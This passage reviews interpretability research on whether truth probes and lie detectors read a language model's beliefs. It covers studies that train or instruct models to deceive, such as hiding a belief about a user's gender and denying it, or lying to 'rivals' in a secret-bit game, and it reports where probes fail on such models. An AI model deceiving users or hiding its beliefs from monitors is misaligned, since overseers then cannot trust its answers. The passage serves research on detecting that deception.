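In models not trained on the claim, the truth probe on Llama mostly classified plausible prompted claims as true, while the falsity count on Qwen marked prompted claims as false. The experiments differ enough that both results could be right.

Llama received the most effective of 20 persuasive system prompts, while Qwen usually received a single sentence. A persuasive prompt might lower the falsity count as well. The readings also come from different points in the text, with the falsity count in the table taken just after the claim and the probe score taken at the end of an answer to a later question. A model could represent a claim as false when processing it and later represent it as the right answer to give.

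The methods could disagree even at a single token, because a truth probe adds up everything in the activation that lies along one direction, while the falsity count counts only falsity words that rank in the top ten. An activation could lie on the true side of the probe's boundary and still make the word "false" more likely. A count of zero doesn't mean that the model represents a claim as true, since a claim about an unfamiliar subject might also produce no falsity words.

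To decide between these explanations, researchers would need to apply both methods to the same model at the same tokens. They could present each false claim once as a bare sentence and once in a persuasive system prompt, then take both readings at the end of the claim and at the end of a test answer. If persuasion is the cause, the falsity count should drop with the persuasive prompt. If timing is the cause, both methods should classify the claim as false at the first position and true at the second. If the methods still disagree at the same token with the same prompt, they are measuring different properties.

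Researchers could also tell the model to scrutinise the claim, then repeat the readings. Slocum and colleagues showed that this instruction can restore the correct answer. If the probe score also returned to favouring the stored fact, the earlier reversal would look more like a response to the prompt than a lasting change in how the model represents the claim. Researchers could also remove the component that promotes falsity words from the activations. If the original Qwen then accepted more false claims, that component would be helping it to reject them, which a count alone can't establish.

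### Evidence that a model believes something

Research on lie detection faces a related problem. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false, so testing a lie detector requires evidence of what the model believes. A model trained to claim that the sky is green might still believe that it is blue, might have come to believe the claim, or might have learned the answer as a reflex.

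The simplest evidence of what a model knows is how it answers a neutral prompt. Cooney and colleagues chose trivia questions that each model had answered correctly under a neutral prompt, then instructed it to lie. The correct answers show that the model has stored the fact, but not what it believes once the new instruction is in its context. Under their definition of lying, the model must know that a statement is false in the same context in which it makes it. They acknowledge that some prompts, such as those that assign a role, might lead a model to sincerely believe the false claim. So a correct answer about Paris in an empty conversation doesn't prove that a model is lying when a later prompt leads it to answer "Italy".

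A model's written reasoning can provide evidence from the right context. Cooney and colleagues trained reasoning models to hold hidden beliefs and deny them, and kept only responses in which the reasoning clearly stated the belief. In one response, the model reasoned that the user was female, then denied knowing the user's gender. But the training examples also contained such reasoning, so the model could have learned to write it without using the belief.

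They therefore also tested whether the belief affected tasks outside the training data. For example, a model that believes the user is female should choose feminine forms when asked to translate a first-person sentence into French, even though the question never mentions gender. On tests like this, the trained Qwen 3.5 27B acted on its hidden belief about gender 60% of the time, and the trained Qwen 3.6 27B did so 78% of the time. These tests are similar to the indirect tasks that Slocum and colleagues used and have the same limit, because prompted models also used their false claims in indirect tasks but gave them up when asked to scrutinise them.

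All of this evidence shares a circularity that Cooney and colleagues point out. To show that a model secretly believes something, researchers have to detect the belief in some setting, so their test cases exclude any belief that is hidden in every setting. Selecting models by their written reasoning also favours detectors that read this reasoning. On the trained models, a judge model that read the reasoning had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.82.

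The activation probes did much worse. One was trained on statements made under honest and deceptive prompts, and its median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on the trained models (chance is 0.5). The follow-up probe, which reads the token where the model answers a follow-up question about whether it lied, fell from 0.81 to 0.65. When Cooney and colleagues put the hidden belief about gender in a system prompt instead of training it in, the follow-up probe scored 0.85. They take this as a sign that finetuning weakened the probe.

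## How a probe's training data decides which side it reports

A truth probe's below-chance score on a model that gives false answers doesn't by itself show that the model has hidden or lost the truth. Cooney and colleagues suspected instead that finetuning had weakened their probe. The probe's training examples can also cause a low score.

The first probe that Lampinen and colleagues trained could have learned either truth or the answer the prompt calls for, and only "opposite day" distinguished the two. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) calls it perfect aliasing when two candidate labels agree on every training example.

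Bürger and colleagues (2024) found a similar problem. A direction learned only from affirmative sentences mixes truth with whether a sentence is negated. They showed that adding negated sentences to the training data separates the two.

### A game with a secret bit

Jayabahu studied the ambiguity with a game in which the true answer and the expected answer can differ. The system prompt states a secret bit, for example "The access flag is currently set to 1." The user then claims to be the model's ally or rival and asks for the value. A model that plays well tells an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers in a code that changes on every trial, such as L for 0 and K for 1, so a probe can't succeed by tracking one letter.

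The probe is a logistic regression trained to predict the secret bit from the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer. On ally trials the secret bit equals the prescribed answer, so a probe trained to predict one is identical to a probe trained to predict the other. On rival trials the two labels are opposites.

This is why the probe's two AUROCs must add up to one on rival trials. Let $s_i$ be the probe's score on trial $i$ and $y_i$ the true bit, with $n_1$ trials where the bit is 1 and $n_0$ where it is 0. The AUROC for the truth is the share of mixed pairs in which the trial with bit 1 scores higher, with ties counting half:

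$$A_{\text{truth}} = \frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\ \sum_{j:\,y_j=0}\Big(\mathbf{1}[s_i>s_j]+\tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{1}[s_i=s_j]\Big)$$

The prescribed answer is $1-y_i$, so scoring the same probe against it swaps the two groups. Every pair that counted as correctly ordered now counts as wrongly ordered, and the reverse. Ties still count half. Therefore

$$A_{\text{prescribed}} = 1 - A_{\text{truth}}$$

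Four rival trials with invented scores show how this works:

| Trial | True bit | Prescribed answer | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

To score the probe against the true bit, we compare A and B with C and D. Only one of the four pairs is in the right order (B above D), so the AUROC is 0.25. Against the prescribed answer, the other three pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. The probe's failure as a truth probe and its fairly good performance as a probe for the prescribed answer are the same finding.

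### What the two kinds of training produced

Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for telling allies the truth and rivals the opposite until it answered falsely on every rival trial. At the last layer, a probe trained only on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials across three training runs. A second probe, trained on both kinds of trial with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000 on the same activations in all three runs. The table compares the two probes in several other models, some of which were instructed rather than trained to deceive rivals.

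| Model | False answers to rivals | Probe trained on ally trials | Probe trained on both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, rewarded | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, other training settings | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

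The models in the last two rows gave rivals the same value whatever the bit was, so about half their answers to rivals were false by chance. Their ally-trained probes still ranked the true bit correctly. Perfect aliasing therefore doesn't determine which property a probe will follow, and neither the training data nor a test on more data of the same kind can show which one it follows.

Which side a probe reports can also depend on the layer it reads. In one of the Gemma runs, the ally-trained probe ranked rival trials correctly in earlier layers, then dropped to 0.354 at layer 26 and to zero from layer 29 to the last layer, 42. A study that read only the last layer would have missed the layers where this probe still worked. In 2024, Mallen and colleagues reported a similar pattern in models finetuned to answer falsely in certain contexts. Middle-layer probes usually gave the correct answer,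 but later ones sometimes followed the model's output.

Reversing the probe would turn a score of 0.006 into 0.994, but the reversed probe would fail on allies. Training on both kinds of trial requires a direction that works for both, and in four of the rewarded models the direction found this way differed clearly from the ally-trained one (a cosine of 0.53 to 0.59). Jayabahu did not keep the scores on held-out ally trials, so we can't confirm from the records that the new direction works for both.

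The second probe also had more training examples, about 700 compared with about 350 for the first. Without a test at equal size, we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from separating the labels. But size seems unlikely to explain a jump from 0.006 to 1.000, because more ally trials alone would leave the ambiguity in place.

This ambiguity affects one of the main findings about prompted claims. Slocum and colleagues trained their standard probe on ordinary questions where the true answer is the expected one. A persuasive system prompt reversed the probe's output, which could mean that the model represented the false claim as true or that the probe had tracked the expected answer all along.

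### A bit in the prompt is not a stored fact

In the Paris example, the true answer is in the model's weights and the false one is in the prompt. In the game, the truth is in the prompt, and nothing in the weights contradicts it. The probe with an AUROC of 1.000 may simply read a copy of the bit the model carried forward from the system prompt. Jayabahu calls this the most important limitation of the result.

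A second version of the game makes the model work out the bit. In one prompt, queue P holds 74 items, queue Q holds 21, and the bit is 1 if P holds fewer than Q, so the bit is 0. In Gemma-2-9B with an instruction to deceive, the probe trained on both kinds of trial stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000 by layer 24. When the prompt stated the bit, it was readable by layer 4, so the rise in later layers probably doesn't come from copying a token. But in one of these tests the model answered only 73.3% of ally trials correctly and deceived rivals only 54.5% of the time, and three attempts to train models on this version with rewards failed. The experiment also tests a comparison of numbers given in the prompt, which may work differently from recalling a fact.

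According to *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), *Liars' Bench* contains 72,863 lies and honest responses that the tested models produced. One set uses questions about hazardous knowledge, which is held in the models' weights. On this set, a probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions and a probe that used a follow-up question both missed the lies. Only a probe trained on the benchmark itself detected them. This fits the idea that information can remain in the activations when a probe trained on other data fails to find it, although the probe trained on the benchmark may have learned signs of lying that have little to do with the facts.

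A probe that recovers the truth also doesn't show that the model uses it. When Jayabahu added the perfect-scoring probe's direction to the rewarded Gemma's activations, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful.

### Keeping one probe or training a new one

Researchers comparing several prompts have to decide whether to use one probe for all of them or train a new one for each. Jayabahu tried both on Llama-3.1-8B, using 15 wordings of the instruction to deceive rivals. The model's weights stayed the same throughout, and this version of the game had no letter code.

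Training a new probe on ally trials for each wording gave AUROCs on rival trials from 0.080 to 1.000. A frozen probe, trained with one wording and applied unchanged to the other 14, scored between 0.875 and 1.000. It never reversed, although the new probes' scores alone would suggest that some wordings reverse the model's representation of the truth. The gap was largest for a wording where the new probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986 on the same trials. Both had classified every held-out ally trial for that wording correctly, so both would have passed the usual check.

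The model's behaviour doesn't explain the spread in probe scores. Two wordings led the model to deceive rivals at nearly the same rate (80.3% and 80.5%), but their new probes scored 0.998 and 0.080. Natarajan and colleagues (2026), whom Jayabahu cites, found a similar effect in about 2,000 deception probes, where the choice of honest and deceptive training prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC on a fixed test set.

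A frozen probe can also mislead. One trained on cases where the bit was stated scored as low as 0.282 when Gemma had to infer the bit, while a new probe reached 1.000 by layer 24. The frozen probe tests whether activations still line up with the old direction, and the new one tests whether any direction separates the answers in the new setting. Jayabahu recommends reporting both. Long and colleagues trained a new probe for each prompt and did not report how a frozen one performed.

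### True and false answers under one persona

The game has one obvious alternative to truth, but probes trained on ordinary text could pick up several. Von Klinski and colleagues looked for them by giving Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B system prompts to role-play 15 characters whose beliefs contradict established facts. Five are from the real world, such as a flat-earther, five are fictional, such as a citizen of Star Trek's Federation, and five are historical, such as a medieval physician. The prompts describe the character but don't state its position on the test questions.

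Each model answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions twice, once as an ordinary assistant and once in character, with a short sentence each time. This gave 8,916 responses. A judge model and then one of the researchers checked that each model's two answers to every question disagreed.

The probes' target is the model's default belief. To establish it, the researchers sampled five answers to each question under the assistant prompt and discarded questions on which the assistant disagreed with the facts. This ensures that the model knows the answer to every remaining question, but it also makes default belief and truth identical on those questions, so the study can't show which of the two a probe follows. Separating them would require questions on which the model shares a common misconception.

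In the original pairs, every true answer follows the assistant prompt and every false one follows a character's prompt, so a probe can predict the label from the system prompt alone. To prevent this, the researchers also placed both true and false answers after the character's prompt. For example, the conspiracy theorist says in one conversation that the Moon landing was filmed in Hollywood and in another that it was real.

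The researchers suspected that three properties other than truth would affect the scores. For each property, they built a test in which it would push the score in the opposite direction from truth.

- **Likelihood.** Models usually give true answers a higher probability. In the original pairs, the true answer was the more probable one 83% of the time. The test is a quiz in which false answers earn points, and after 16 rounds of mostly false answers another false answer is more probable than a true one.
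- **Persona belief.** The character may hold the false belief. In one example, the prompt tells the model to play Nora, who privately thinks that 7 times 6 is 13, but leaves the reply free to agree or disagree with her.
- **Compliance.** True answers usually follow the instructions. In the test, the model must give a sum in square brackets. The correct answer to 7 + 6 appears as "(13)", which breaks the rule, and the wrong one as "[11]", which follows it.

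The table gives AUROCs for Llama. The first two columns use the character data, with each answer following its own prompt in the first column and both answers following the character's prompt in the second. The rows are eight probes from earlier work, a version of the first one adapted to chats, and a new probe.

| What the probe was trained on | Own prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
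|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain true and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Honest or untruthful instructions | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Characters with a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
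| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Most of the earlier probes look useful when each answer follows its own prompt. But when both answers follow the character's prompt, the score of the probe trained on replies to "Did you lie?" drops from 0.901 to 0.328. Inserting an answer doesn't by itself explain the drop, because the probe scored 0.991 when the researchers placed both answers after the ordinary assistant prompt. A model playing a conspiracy theorist may treat the true answer as the lie when asked the follow-up question, which would explain the reversal.

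Every earlier probe but one ranked most compliance pairs in the wrong order, but the compliance results don't predict which probes fail on the characters. The probe trained on replies that repeat or contradict the prompt had the lowest compliance score, 0.032, and still reached 0.901 when both answers came after the character's prompt. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three tests with scores of at least 0.990 but scored 0.171 on the characters. Other properties must also affect the scores, as von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge.

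The likelihood test also has a weakness. Each round of the quiz, including the last, states the "factual assessment" of the question before the model answers, so a probe could score well by detecting whether the answer matches that assessment. The probe in the secret-bit game could similarly have read the bit from the prompt.

### What improved the new probe

The new probe is trained on affirmative and negated statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements, presented in a chat. Von Klinski and colleagues added yes-or-no questions with a system prompt that orders the wrong answer. For example, "No matter the question, always answer with No" precedes a question about whether oxygen has the symbol O. They inserted both answers and labelled "Yes" as true. In these examples, the false answer follows the instruction and has more than 99% of the probability, so a probe that tracked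 compliance or likelihood instead of truth would get them wrong.

The researchers point out that the probe's perfect scores on the confounder tests are expected, given how it was trained. Its scores on the characters are better evidence because its training data contain no characters. When both answers came after the character's prompt, it scored 0.976 on Llama, 0.900 on Gemma 3 and 0.988 on Gemma 4. The lowest score for any character was 0.693, for a British wizard on Gemma 3. Fictional characters were the hardest on all three models, perhaps because the models' training text describes their worlds in detail.

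On Gemma 3, the probe trained on replies that repeat or contradict the prompt outperformed it in one of these tests, scoring 0.934.

The training data also explain less of the improvement than the comparison first suggests. When the researchers changed the original probe one step at a time, the largest gain on the characters came from reading a different token. Moving from the last word of the statement to the marker that ends the assistant's turn raised Llama's score with both answers after the character's prompt from 0.607 to 0.898. Adding the chat format changed little (0.885), and adding the questions with ordered wrong answers raised the score to about 0.975. Those questions made the decisive difference on compliance, raising the score from 0.105 to 1.000. Which side a probe reports therefore depends on both its training examples and its position in the text.

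### Statements in the user's turn

von Klinski and colleagues object to the way Sturgeon and colleagues tested characters such as Darwin. That study placed each false statement in the user's turn, so it isn't clear that the model would have made the statement itself. A low truth score for the aether could show how a model playing Darwin rates someone else's claim, while the same model might rate its own reply differently.

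Sturgeon and colleagues cite an appendix for similar results in the assistant's turn, but it gives no scores for that turn. It covers whether the probe's direction stays stable when they finetune a model. Their checks that the models adopted the characters help only partly, because they used general questions about identity and outlook rather than the test statements.

The newer data don't overturn their conclusion, though. On the same model, Llama 3.3 70B, the new probe ranks the model's own false answers below true ones while the character's prompt is in place, which is consistent with the low scores in the user's turn. But AUROC only compares answers with each other, so this result doesn't show whether the false answers fall on the false side of the boundary.

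The plain-statement probe in the table, which resembles the one Sturgeon and colleagues used, scored only 0.628 on Llama. But it read layer 18, whereas theirs worked in chats at layer 56. The low score may therefore come from the choice of layer and doesn't necessarily apply to their main results.

The objection doesn't affect the reversals that Lampinen and colleagues found in long conversations, because they scored answers in the assistant's turn.

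### A test on stored facts

Neither study tests a stored fact against a claim that a conversation asserts at length. A test that did so would start with facts the model gives consistently when asked without context, and would never state the true answer in the prompt. For training, it would use facts other than the one about Paris, in four combinations:

| Context | Answer to "Which country is Tokyo in?" | True | Expected |
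|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | Japan | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary question | Brazil | No | No |
| Instruction to answer "Brazil" | Japan | Yes | No |
| Instruction to answer "Brazil" | Brazil | No | Yes |

A probe trained on only the first two rows could fit the labels perfectly without tracking truth, but only truth fits the labels across all four. A comparison probe trained on the first two rows should get as many examples as the probe trained on all four, a control the secret-bit experiment lacked. Mixing contexts need not make a probe less accurate. *The Geometry of Lies* cites earlier work in which a probe trained on several settings together did about as well as the best probe trained on a single setting.

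The training data should leave out conversations that assert false claims. If researchers trained a probe on such conversations and labelled the stored facts as true, a high score would show that the facts are recoverable, as the bit was, but not that the model still treats them as true. The conversation about Paris and Italy would be new data for a frozen probe trained on the four combinations. If that probe still favoured France, the model would still represent the stored fact along a direction learned without this conversation. If it favoured Italy, a new probe trained on similar conversations about other cities could show whether the fact was still recoverable along another direction.

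Researchers should test the true and the false answer after the same conversation and report the raw score for each. They should also take readings at two tokens, the answer itself and the end of the turn. Lampinen and colleagues found reversals on Gemma 3 27B, while the new probe scored well on the same model, but the two results come from conversations of different lengths and from different tokens. No one has yet varied length and token separately.

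Some of the false replies should be the model's own. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes a way to get them without instructing the tested model to lie. A generator model first plays a liar or an honest character for four, six or eight exchanges with a user. In the liar's conversations, the lies are presented as the tested model's own earlier turns, and it keeps lying when the user asks a direct yes-or-no question. A written note about invented events, such as a laboratory's test results, determines what is true in those scenarios. To adapt the method, researchers would replace the note with facts from the model's weights, including some that the model has learned wrongly. On those facts, a probe that follows the stored answer would give a different result from one that follows the truth.
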